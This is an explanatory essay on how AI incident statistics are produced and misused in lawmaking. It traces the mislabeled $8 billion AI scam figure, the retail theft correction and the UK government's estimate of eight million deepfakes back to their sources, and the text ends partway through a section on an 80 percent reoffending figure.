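# How Reliable Are the Incident Statistics That Shape AI Risk Policy?

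## What AI incident statistics are and who produces them

AI incident statistics are counts of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Some people also use the term for related figures, such as money lost to scams that involve AI, or counts of deepfakes in circulation and reports of AI-generated abuse images. Public databases, police complaint desks, pollsters and security companies all publish such numbers. Legislators cite them to explain why a law is needed, and journalists to show how fast a problem is growing. The producers do not share a definition, so two figures that sound alike may measure quite different things.

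In the summer of 2026, a figure for scams of every kind was reported as a figure for AI scams. On July 29, the US Senate Aging Committee held a hearing on fraud against older people, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). In the *Chairman's Opening Remarks* (2026), Senator Rick Scott said that Americans over 60 lost $7.7 billion to scams of every kind in 2025, counting only the scams people had reported. The same day, the office of Kirsten Gillibrand, the committee's senior Democrat, issued a press release titled *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026). It put "nearly $8 billion" directly under that headline and explained further down that AI-related scams made up over $350 million of the total. The next day, the public radio station WSHU attributed the whole sum to AI in *Seniors lost $8 billion to AI scams last year* (2026). That sum is more than 22 times the AI-related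 amount.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public can report online crime. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025, with losses of $7.748 billion. Of those complaints, 3,143 are labeled "AI Related", with losses of $352 million.

The smaller number, $352 million, is the amount that older Americans reported losing in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI includes a complaint if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the scammers used AI. A victim who never suspected that the voice on the phone was a clone would not mention AI. A victim who lost savings to a fake "AI trading" fund probably would, even if the scammers used only an ordinary website. We therefore cannot tell from the complaints alone whether scammers stole more or less than $352 million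 with AI's help.

### Five kinds of source

The FBI's figure comes from complaints, so it includes a crime only if someone notices it, decides to report it and finds the form. The CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs for suspected child sexual exploitation, also depends on reports, but US law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse material they become aware of.

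The best-known counts of AI harms in general are based on news coverage. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalog that human editors build mainly from submitted news reports. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it with donations and substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has an automated counterpart, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort news articles. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports that work, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

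Sean McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. An older page on the site, *Initial Collection Methodology*, more modestly describes the entries as representative of "public incidents" and not of everything known to have gone wrong in the industry. The page contrasts AI with aviation, where US law requires the industry to report its accidents. AI companies had no such duty when the collection began, so the editors turned to the press. McGregor says companies still volunteer so little because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

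Surveys can find people who never complained to anyone. In a July report on scams, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited one survey by the Pew Research Center and another by Gallup with the Stop Scams Alliance. Official documents also cite vendor figures, which are numbers published by companies that sell products against the harm. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) states that over 82 percent of phishing emails are now made with AI's help, and links the claim to a press release from KnowBe4, which sells email security and anti-phishing training. Mandatory reports are the newest source. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

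| Kind of source | Who counts | What triggers an entry | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based database | Editors at the AI Incident Database; software at the OECD | A news story about a harm or a near harm | Donors, foundations, research institutes |
| Survey | A polling organization or statistical agency | A respondent's answer that something happened | A government, foundation or campaign group |
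| Vendor's detection count | A company that sells protection | Its own software flags a message, image or login | The company, out of sales |
| Hotline or complaint desk | The FBI; NCMEC | A victim, witness or platform files a report | Mostly taxpayers |
| Mandatory report | A regulator, from companies' filings | An event crosses a legal threshold | The reporting company and the regulator |

Money affects these numbers even when everyone reports honestly. A security company sees the emails its own customers receive and few others. Contributors to the AIID can process only as much news as they have time for. Its site credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so a good part of the total depends on how many hours one person can work.

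### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The AIID defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), "alleged" means that editors record publicly documented claims without ruling on whether each one is true. The guide applies a but-for test to "implicated", excluding an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the only cause, or even the main one.

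An event counts as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. An attempted fraud counts if a bank employee stops the victim from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Editors use a separate category, "AI issue", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

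The OECD defines an AI incident differently from the AIID, as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The interrupted fraud involving the bank employee is an incident under the AIID's rules but most naturally a hazard under the OECD's, because no money was lost. The two sources' incident counts therefore cover different kinds of events, and a figure that combines AIM's incidents and hazards as "harms" includes events that caused no actual harm.

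The OECD's definition is not the stricter one in every respect. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, left AIM out of their analysis of 499 incidents, in part because they judged its definition broader than the AIID's, presumably because it includes a "circumstance or series of events" and they wanted single events. The OECD published its terms in May 2024, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and adopts a working one that covers both harm and near misses.

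### Numerators and denominators

An incident count is only the numerator of a rate. The denominator is exposure, which is the number of people, uses or systems that could have suffered or caused the harm. The AI Incident Database's page on its criteria gives an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970, a comparison that works only because somebody also counted passenger miles. AI has no agreed equivalent of the passenger mile. Chatbot conversations, faces scanned at an airport and miles of automated driving are all exposure, and there is no obvious way to add them together.

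The choice of denominator changes the impression a figure gives. In the FBI's data, AI-related complaints from people over 60 account for 1.6 percent of that group's complaints and 4.5 percent of its losses. Neither percentage is an older person's chance of falling for an AI scam, which would need a denominator of all older people, including the great majority who filed no complaint.

Two further terms describe how common a harm is. Prevalence is the share of a population affected at a given time or over a stated period. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 adults have ever been the subject of a sexual deepfake, 10 of them for the first time this year. Lifetime prevalence is 5 percent, and incidence this year is about 1 percent. A careless reader can easily mistake the first figure for the second and conclude that 50 people become victims each year.

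A database of incidents does not give their incidence or prevalence, because it has no defined population to use as a denominator. Li and colleagues use "prevalence" for the share of their 499 recorded incidents that involved each type of harm. They warn that their data probably do not represent the scope or frequency of real-world harms.

### How a count can double

A simple identity connects what happens in the world to what ends up in the record:

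**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate**

The number of harms on record (R) equals exposure (E) times the harm rate times the reporting rate. If H is the number of real harms, the harm rate is H/E, the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the reporting rate is R/H, the share of real harms that are recorded. The equation R = E × (H/E) × (R/H) is always true because E and H cancel.

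If people use a chatbot a million times a year, one use in 1,000 does harm, and one harm in 10 reaches a database, the database gains 100 entries that year. The table shows the effect of doubling each factor in turn.

| | Uses | Harm rate | Real harms | Reporting rate | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
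| Harm rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart, but a legislator would want to treat them differently. If use doubled, twice as many people were harmed, although the chatbot is no worse than before. If the harm rate doubled, the chatbot or the way people use it has become worse. If the reporting rate doubled, no additional people were harmed. The factors can also move in opposite directions. If use quadruples while the harm rate halves, the count still doubles, although each use is half as risky as before.

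The AIID's totals raise this problem. Booth reports that they rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, which compounds to more than a doubling. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, which is a change in the reporting rate, but we can't tell from the count alone how large that part is. The count for a given year can also grow after the year is over, when no more incidents can occur in it and only the reporting rate can change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of the AIID's yearly totals, includes a note that the figures for past years keep changing.

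The identity covers only genuine harms, each counted once. False positives (cases wrongly counted as the harm) and duplicates inflate the total further. For example, adding 100 spurious entries to 100 genuine ones doubles the total without any change in use, harm rate or reporting rate. The FBI acknowledges that some people may have filed more than one complaint about the same loss, though it removes repeated losses as far as it can.

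Dollar totals also depend on the average loss per complaint. AI-related complaints from people over 60 average about $112,000, compared with $38,500 for all complaints in that age group. With averages this high, a modest number of very large losses could change the dollar total substantially while barely changing the number of complaints.

### Errors in both directions

Complaint data also leave out most of the harm they are meant to count, so the radio headline does not show that figures for AI harm are inflated overall. *What About Scams*, which Nicholas Rubando wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, cites a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey that found six unreported online crimes for every reported one, a reporting rate of one in seven. Winters (2026), who testified for the same federation at the July hearing, put the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported sum.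 The Senate Aging Committee repeated an estimate with a still wider gap from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion in 2024, against $2.4 billion reported.

To report a scam as AI-related, the victim must recognize that AI was used. The FBI says that investment complaints with a reported AI connection account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and it takes the gap to show that many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. That may well be right, but the gap would look the same if the other scams used no AI.

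Applying the multipliers from Winters, 7 and 25, to the $352 million gives a range of about $2.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The headline's $8 billion falls inside that range, although it is wrong as an account of the FBI's data. The range does not confirm the $8 billion figure, because the multipliers are for scams in general and may not fit complaints that mention AI, some of which may involve no AI at all. Still, finding the mistake establishes only that the FBI's data do not support $8 billion, not that the true loss is smaller. Someone deciding on a bill also needs to know how far wrong the figure could be, in which direction, and whether an error of that size would change the decision.

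## Establishing what a figure does in a law

How accurate a figure needs to be depends on its use. A figure cited only to show that a problem exists can be several times too high and still make the point, but an error of a third can give the wrong answer when the figure is used to calculate whether a rule is worth its cost. A quick way to tell these uses apart is to find the sentence that relies on the figure, halve or double the number, and check whether the argument still holds.

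### Four uses

Lawmakers use figures about harm to draw attention to a problem, justify acting on it, set a law's scope or penalties, and estimate the law's costs and benefits.

A figure needs the least accuracy when it is used to draw attention to a problem. In *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), the House Oversight Committee's transcript of a March 2024 hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly cites "a 2023 study" for the claim that 98 percent of online deepfake videos are pornographic and that women are the subjects of 99 percent of them. If the true share were 80 percent, the subcommittee would have had the same reason to meet.

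A figure matters more when someone offers it as a reason to legislate. In *Ending the Scourge*, DeLaune (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that the CyberTipline received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, and that new legislation was needed. That argument works only if the problem is too large, or growing too fast, for existing law to handle. A legislator might reasonably vote differently depending on whether offenders had become more active or platforms had started reporting more, but should not do so over whether the increase was 1,325 percent or 900 percent.

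Incident totals are little help in setting a law's limits. The GUARD Act, as Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) to anyone under 18. Even an accurate count of minors harmed by chatbots would not show that 18 is a better limit than 16. To choose between those ages, legislators would need harm rates by age, and to set fines, they would need some idea of what a company gains by breaking the rule.

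Estimates of costs and benefits are the most demanding, because any error in the figure passes straight into the result. Suppose a rule would cost banks $50 million a year and prevent a tenth of what older Americans lose to AI-related scams. Three of the loss figures from the July hearing on fraud would give these results:

| Annual losses | Basis for the figure | Losses prevented | Worth $50 million? |
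|---|---|---|---|
| $352 million | FBI complaints that mention AI | $35 million | No |
| $2.5 billion | The same, if victims report a seventh of losses | $250 million | Yes |
| $7.7 billion | Reported scams of every kind, mislabeled as AI | $770 million | Yes |

The rule pays for itself if true losses exceed $500 million, so an analyst needs only good grounds for thinking that the total is above or below that amount. Someone who took the FBI's figure as the whole loss would reject the rule, which would be a mistake if victims report less than about 70 percent of their losses. Someone who used the mislabeled figure might approve a good rule on bad evidence, and would also approve a rule costing $700 million.

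### How figures get into law

A legislative finding has the most formal standing because it is a statement of fact in the bill itself. Representative María Elvira Salazar's No AI FRAUD Act, introduced in January 2024, would have given people a property right in their own voice and likeness. In its findings, the drafters cited a Department of Homeland Security report for the figure of more than 100,000 computer-generated fake nude images of women, made without their consent, as of October 2020. That figure was over three years old when the bill was introduced and predated most of the image generators that worried Congress. The drafters also cited individual cases, including fake nude images of high school girls in Westfield, New Jersey. Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the Westfield victims, testified at the hearing where Connolly gave the 98 percent figure. Her account was evidence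 that the harm happens and that the school had handled it badly, but not of how often it happens.

Many laws have no findings. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act sets out these offenses and duties without findings, so anyone who wants to know which figures persuaded Congress has to look in speeches, press releases and hearing records.

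Committee staff also write reports and briefing papers, usually with footnotes or links. The citations make a figure easier to check but not necessarily more reliable. The link for the Senate Aging Committee's 82 percent figure on phishing emails, for example, leads only to the vendor's press release.

Sponsors' press releases get less checking and more coverage. Announcing the GUARD Act, Hawley said that more than 70 percent of American children were using AI chatbots of this kind. The number resembles one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which had reported that July that 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion at least once. If that is the source, "teenagers" became "children" and "have tried" became "are using". Either version measures exposure, which matters for the bill's scope because it suggests how many young people a ban would affect,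 but it doesn't show how many of them chatbots have hurt.

Advocates can put figures on the official record by testifying at hearings. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Price (2025) testified for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, that the availability of AI-generated forged pornography rose 464 percent between 2022 and 2023. The footnote cites an infographic from a website named Home Security Heroes. Price also repeated the 98 and 99 percent figures and NCMEC's 67,000 reports. At the 2024 hearing, the chair had the witnesses swear to tell the truth. Such an oath commits witnesses to honesty, but it doesn't ensure that the figures they quote are accurate. Connolly, as a committee member, gave his figures without taking an oath.

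Impact assessments, unlike the other documents, are supposed to compare costs with benefits. The European Commission's 2021 assessment for the AI Act used a study it had commissioned to put the cost of compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. Companies can check that estimate against their own accounts once the rules apply. Estimating the benefits the same way would require knowing how many harms the rules prevent, which company accounts don't show. Congress does not produce assessments like this for its own bills. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the government and whether it would impose large costs on states or businesses, but leaves it to the bill's supporters to estimate the size of the harm.

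### Why little stops a bad number

US courts rarely strike down a law because one of the figures behind it was wrong. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television operators challenged a federal rule that required some of them, but not others, to obtain a local franchise. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, holding that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The challengers had to rule out every conceivable justification for it, including ones that Congress had never considered. Under this test, proving that a statistic is false does little to overturn a law, because a court can uphold the law for a different reason even if the statistic was the real one.

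The test is stricter when a law burdens speech. *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* concerned a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations, which Congress believed might otherwise fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and sent the case back for more evidence, which the parties spent 18 months collecting. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four, requiring only that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not that it had been right.

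Laws that single out speech for its content face an even harder test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. Some AI laws could face this scrutiny, particularly those about what a chatbot may say to a teenager or which synthetic images people may publish, but a law that funds a fraud task force almost certainly would not. Courts will therefore probably examine the evidence behind some AI laws, but usually only after the laws pass, and only if somebody sues.

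The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, requires federal agencies to have standards for the quality of the information they publish and to let affected people ask for corrections. The act does not apply to Congress, so a company that believes an FBI statistic is wrong can ask the FBI to correct it, but has no such procedure for a senator's press release or a bill's findings. The law is weak even against agencies, because a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that it gives nobody an enforceable right to have information corrected.

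The UK Statistics Authority, which is independent of ministers and reports to Parliament, can object in an open letter when a politician misuses official statistics. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, about the claim that leaving the European Union would give Britain back control of £350 million a week. Norgrove called the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics" because it confused gross and net payments. Johnson disputed the letter and did not withdraw the claim. The Authority can embarrass a minister, but it cannot stop a bill or force a minister to retract a figure. Still, the letter gave journalists and opponents an authoritative correction to quote. No US body has the job of writing such letters to members of Congress.

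### The retail theft figure

In the best-documented recent American case, a trade reporter checked the figure. In April 2023 the National Retail Federation (NRF), the largest US retail trade group, published a report on organized retail crime with K2 Integrity, a risk advisory firm. According to the report, US retailers lost $94.5 billion of inventory in 2021, nearly half of it to organized crime. Retailers call such losses "shrink", which includes employee theft, shoplifting by individuals and bookkeeping errors, as well as theft by gangs.

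The NRF had not measured the share due to organized crime. D'Innocenzio (2023), in *Retail group forced to correct ‘inaccurate’ report*, explains how a K2 analyst arrived at it. The $94.5 billion came from the NRF's survey of retailers. Ben Dugan, then president of the Coalition of Law Enforcement and Retail, told a Senate committee in 2021 that organized retail crime cost retailers $45 billion a year, citing the coalition itself. The analyst combined the two figures, and $45 billion is about 48 percent of $94.5 billion.

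David Johnston, an NRF vice president, told D'Innocenzio that he had been unable to confirm where the coalition got its $45 billion figure, but noted that a 2016 NRF survey had put total shrink, from every cause, at $45 billion. If Dugan's figure came from that survey, which nobody has confirmed, an old total for all inventory losses was presented as a current estimate of losses from organized crime alone.

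The NRF could have caught the mistake from its own survey. RetailWire's *NRF Corrects Misreported Data, Highlights Organized Retail Crime* (2023) notes that the survey attributed 37 percent of 2021 losses to external theft of all kinds. That comes to about $35 billion, including theft by individual shoplifters, so organized gangs cannot have stolen $45 billion of goods.

According to the radio program On the Media, Daphne Howland, a reporter at the trade site Retail Dive, checked the $45 billion figure in November 2023 and found no basis for it. By December 1 the NRF had removed from the report the claim, the references to Dugan's coalition and every estimate of the total cost of organized retail crime. A spokesperson told Retail TouchPoints that K2's analyst had inferred the share by linking the survey with Dugan's testimony (*NRF Retracts Claim that Organized Retail Crime Accounted for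 'Nearly Half'*). Johnston told D'Innocenzio that the NRF had missed the error.

Retail Brew's *NRF removes ‘mistaken’ fact on severity of organized retail crime* (2023) observed that the NRF was still lobbying for the Combating Organized Retail Crime Act of 2023 after the correction. On December 12, less than two weeks after the revision, Johnston (2023) complained to a House subcommittee about press articles that "downplay ORC [organized retail crime] or argue about data". In place of a dollar figure, he offered a survey of 232 retail security professionals at an NRF conference, 90 percent of whom said that organized retail crime was a bigger risk than three years earlier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to support the same bill and a related one in the House, and counted 34 state laws on the subject.

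It is difficult to show that any of these laws depended on the mistaken figure. The 2023 federal bill was already before Congress when the April report came out, so "nearly half" cannot have inspired it. Dugan's $45 billion had been in the Senate's records since 2021, and lobbyists used both numbers to argue that Congress should act. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley reintroduced it in 2025. McBride (2025), head of asset protection at the clothing company American Eagle Outfitters, thanked him in the testimony *Beyond Smash and Grab*.

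The sponsors did not reuse the withdrawn figure in the new version, but they relied on the same trade group, the NRF. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Combating Organized Retail Crime Act of 2025*, names the NRF and CargoNet, a database of reported cargo thefts, as the sources of data for the findings. In the findings of the text that went to the House, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the drafters cite the NRF for a 93 percent rise in larceny incidents between 2019 and 2023 and CargoNet for a 27 percent rise in cargo thefts in 2024.

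The 93 percent comes from retailers' own counts, and police data differ greatly from it. D'Innocenzio describes a study of 24 large cities by the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan research group. Reported shoplifting was 16 percent higher in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2019, but 7 percent lower without New York City. The retailers could still be right. Ernesto Lopez, a co-author of the study, said that nobody knows how many thefts stores report to the police, so stores could have recorded a large increase that never reached police files. But someone who read only the bill would not learn that the trend was in dispute.

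The House debated the bill on May 12, 2026, under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments from the floor. Representative Brad Knott, who managed the bill for the Republicans, acknowledged that the crime was difficult to quantify. He then estimated, "conservatively", that it cost businesses up to $100 billion a year directly, according to the Congressional Record. That is more than the NRF's figure for all inventory losses in 2021, though the two are not quite comparable because Knott included cargo theft and gift card fraud. His wording also makes it unclear whether $100 billion was a minimum, as "conservatively" usually implies, or a maximum, as "up to" does. Jamie Raskin, speaking for the Democrats, put the cost at tens of billions.

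Small errors in the findings suggest that they received little attention. One finding contains the misspelling "includin" and calls a 2024 California ballot measure a constitutional reform, although it changed ordinary statutes. The House passed the bill by 348 votes to 60, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 12, 2026* (2026).

The $45 billion figure reappeared in Senate testimony in July 2025, when Stephan (2025) attributed to Capital One an estimate that US stores lost that much to retail theft in 2024. This may be an independent estimate that happens to match Dugan's, but people have now used the same sum for all inventory losses, for organized crime and for theft in general.

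Even if every number in the bill's findings were right, the numbers would mainly support the case for doing something. The bill's central provisions need different evidence. Federal law already covers moving or receiving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more, and the bill would let prosecutors reach that amount by adding up goods over 12 months. To judge whether $5,000 a year separates professional thieves from petty ones, legislators would need to know how much individual offenders steal, which a percentage rise in incidents doesn't show. The bill would also create a coordination center inside Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The center would have to publish annual reports on trends in the crime, so Congress would get official trend figures only after creating it.

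More recently, the National Retail Federation's *The missing link in fighting organized retail crime* reported that shoplifting incidents fell 12.4 percent on average between 2024 and 2025, but it still called for the federal law. This is consistent, since a problem can shrink and remain serious, but the case for urgency no longer rests on a rising trend in shoplifting.

The main opposition in the Senate has concerned surveillance. Supporters filed the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and more than 125 organizations objected to the powers it would give the Department of Homeland Security (Miller, 2026, *Dick Durbin's last hurrah is blasted by state and national groups*). Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union said that it defines its key terms too loosely and would give the department access to retailers' camera footage (Starks, 2026, *Retail theft bill spurs 'very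 large and very dangerous' surveillance fears*). Supporters replied that it adds no new surveillance authority. In September, Howland (2026, *How the retail crime bill could bolster ICE*) described the bill as close to becoming law, but the Vera Institute of Justice wrote that it looked stalled (*CORCA Looks Stalled in Congress amid Growing Surveillance Concerns*). On November 11, a freight industry group was still urging Congress to include it in the final defense act (STAT Times, 2026, *AfA urges Congress to pass cargo theft bill*).

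## Tracing a figure to its first source

Daphne Howland found the flaw in the retail theft figure by asking where the $45 billion came from. Anyone can trace a figure about AI the same way, and doing so usually takes patience more than statistical training.

To trace a figure, a researcher first copies the sentence that uses it, word for word, with its date. The researcher then opens the cited source, finds the number there, copies that sentence too, and keeps going backward. If a sentence cites nothing, the researcher searches for earlier uses of the number together with the words around it. Exact copies matter because one version often differs from the next by a single word, which a paraphrase would hide. The researcher compares each sentence with the one before it and notes any change in the verb ("forecast", "estimated" or "counted"), the attribution, the date, the place or the unit.

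A trace can stop at a method or a dead end. A method is an explanation of what somebody counted, where and how. A dead end is a text that gives the number with no explanation or source. Nobody outside can check a figure that leads to a dead end, though it may still be correct.

### Eight million deepfakes

In 2026 the trade site Parameter reported that about eight million deepfake incidents "occurred across Britain last year". It attributed the number to the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that connects police and officials with technology companies.

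The British government had published the number at least three times. The latest was in a case study from February 19, 2026, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which states that "around eight million deepfakes were shared" in 2025. A Home Office press release from two weeks earlier, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, states that 8,000,000 "are estimated to have been shared". The earliest version, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, is a case study about ACE's work that describes the eight million as "projected". It was new around February 2025, when Biometric Update covered it in *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*.

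Over a year, officials went from presenting eight million as a forecast to presenting it as a fact. They gave no source in any of the three documents and didn't say where people had shared the deepfakes. But they wrote throughout about the threat to the UK, which probably explains why Parameter placed all eight million in Britain.

The news outlets Cyprus Mail and The Paypers made the number sound more official by attributing it to "government figures", which many readers will take to mean that the government collected the data. Colman, the head of the detection company Reality Defender, had already called the 2025 case study a "UK government study", although it describes ACE's projects and contains no research on how many deepfakes exist.

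Other writers attribute the estimate to DeepStrike, a company that sells security testing. They include Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, and IBTimes UK, in *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files*, which also changes deepfakes "shared" to deepfakes produced. Longterm Wiki's *Deepfake Statistics 2025* is a saved copy of DeepStrike's page from September 2025. It says that deepfake files had "surged" to 8 million, although almost four months of the year remained, and a graphic on the same page labeled the number as projected. DeepStrike has since rewritten the page, and in the November 2026 version, *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, Khalil (2025) explains that the company had only been repeating the British government's estimate.

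The 500,000 figure for 2023 has a clearer origin. On May 30, 2023, *Deepfaking it* (Ulmer and Tong, 2023) reported for Reuters that DeepMedia, a company working on detection tools, expected people to share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide that year. The article gives no method for the forecast. The starting point of the comparison was therefore a prediction too, although by 2024 the marketing agency Spiralytics had restated it in the past tense.

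| Date | Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ulmer and Tong | DeepMedia estimates that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" worldwide in 2023 | First known version, a forecast |
| 2024 | Spiralytics | Users "shared around 500,000" in 2023 | Verb: the forecast became a fact |
| About February 2025 | UK government | "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025" | New number; no mention of DeepMedia, "video and voice" or "globally" |
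| September 2025 | Longterm Wiki, copy of DeepStrike's page | Files "surged" from 500K to 8M | Verb: a rise that had already happened |
| December 2025 | Lyu | DeepStrike "estimates" about 8 million | Attribution: a security company |
| February 5, 2026 | UK government | "estimated to have been shared" | Verb, and a definition that includes images |
| February 2026 | Cyprus Mail | "according to government figures" | Attribution: official data |
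| February 19, 2026 | UK government | "were shared" | Verb: a plain fact |
| 2026 | Parameter | "deepfake incidents" that "occurred across Britain" | Place and unit |

The figures for the two years are not comparable because they use different definitions of a deepfake. DeepMedia's forecast covered video and voice. In the February 2026 press release, officials defined deepfakes as fake images, videos and audio "designed to deceive", which adds still images but excludes anything made as an open joke. A rise from 500,000 under the first definition to eight million under the second would not mean that the number of deepfakes had grown sixteenfold.

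Writers also garbled the growth rate. Identity Week described eight million as "an increase of 500,000 from 2023", which would put the 2023 total at 7.5 million. Parameter called it nearly quadruple the 2023 volume, which implies about 2 million. Lyu gave annual growth as "nearing 900%", but that rate would have turned 500,000 into about 50 million in two years. Khalil points out that going from 500,000 to eight million implies roughly fourfold growth a year, or an annual increase of 300%.

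### Where the eight million may have come from

Eight million is exactly 16 times 500,000. A quantity that doubles every six months doubles four times in two years, which gives the same result:

**500,000 × 2⁴ = 8,000,000**

That doubling rate had already appeared in 2020, when Discover reported that Sensity, an Amsterdam company that tracks deepfakes, had found 49,081 deepfake videos online that June and that the numbers were "doubling nearly every six months". Our best guess is that somebody applied Sensity's growth rate from three years earlier to DeepMedia's forecast for 2023.

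This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no one has confirmed it. *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper from Proofly, another company that sells deepfake detection, comes closest to confirming it. The paper starts with DeepMedia's 500,000 and calls the projected 8 million "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months". But it cites no document for the projection, and Proofly may just have noticed the same pattern. A vendor blog, VoxBooster, credits the projection to "DeepMedia, 2024" without a title. It describes the growth as doubling every year, which would have produced only 2 million.

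If the inference is right, the eight million figure depends on a growth rate that had slowed within months. According to the list Spiralytics compiled, Sensity counted 85,047 videos in December 2020, up 73 percent from June. Four increases of 73 percent would take 500,000 to about 4.5 million. If Sensity's count had doubled every six months after December 2020, it would have passed 5 million by the end of 2023, when another company's census found 95,820, though the two companies may have searched in different places. Sensity was also counting the videos online at a given moment, while DeepMedia was forecasting how many videos people would share in a year, and there is no particular reason for those two quantities to grow at the same rate.

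Nobody appears to have published a count for 2025 that could replace the projection. Khalil writes that no authoritative system counts every deepfake on the internet. Several groups measured something narrower. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), researchers collected images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around the election and ran them through a detector they had trained. This kind of study can estimate how common deepfakes were on those platforms that week, but we could not scale the estimate up to the world. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, recorded 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025. Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices and detection tools, verified 1,567 for the whole year, according to Khalil.

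These totals neither support nor refute the eight million, because a single incident can involve one file or a million. Resemble AI linked 3.46 million files to 821 attacks in the first half of 2026, and one high-volume tool produced much of that total. If the documented cases alone produced millions of files in six months, the worldwide total for 2025 may have been well above eight million, especially with images included. Colman found the projection small compared with what Reality Defender observes, though he has detection software to sell. The trace gives good reason to distrust the eight million figure, but not to think the real number is lower.

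### The 80 percent reoffending rate

An older American figure went through the same kinds of change, and courts relied on it for years. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered a Kansas prison treatment program that required sex offenders to disclose their whole sexual history, including crimes the state could still prosecute. When Robert Lile refused, the prison cut his privileges and ordered his transfer to a higher-security unit. He argued that this punished him for using his right against self-incrimination.

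The Court ruled against Lile five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, stressed the value of treatment. He wrote that the rate at which untreated offenders commit new crimes "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" and called this a "frightening and high risk of recidivism".

*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the citation back. Kennedy cited a 1988 manual for prison therapists, published by the National Institute of Corrections, which is part of the Justice Department. He had probably found it in a brief that Solicitor General Ted Olson filed in support of Kansas. The manual's preface warns that its views are not necessarily the department's. Its only source for the 80 percent figure was a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a magazine for the general public.

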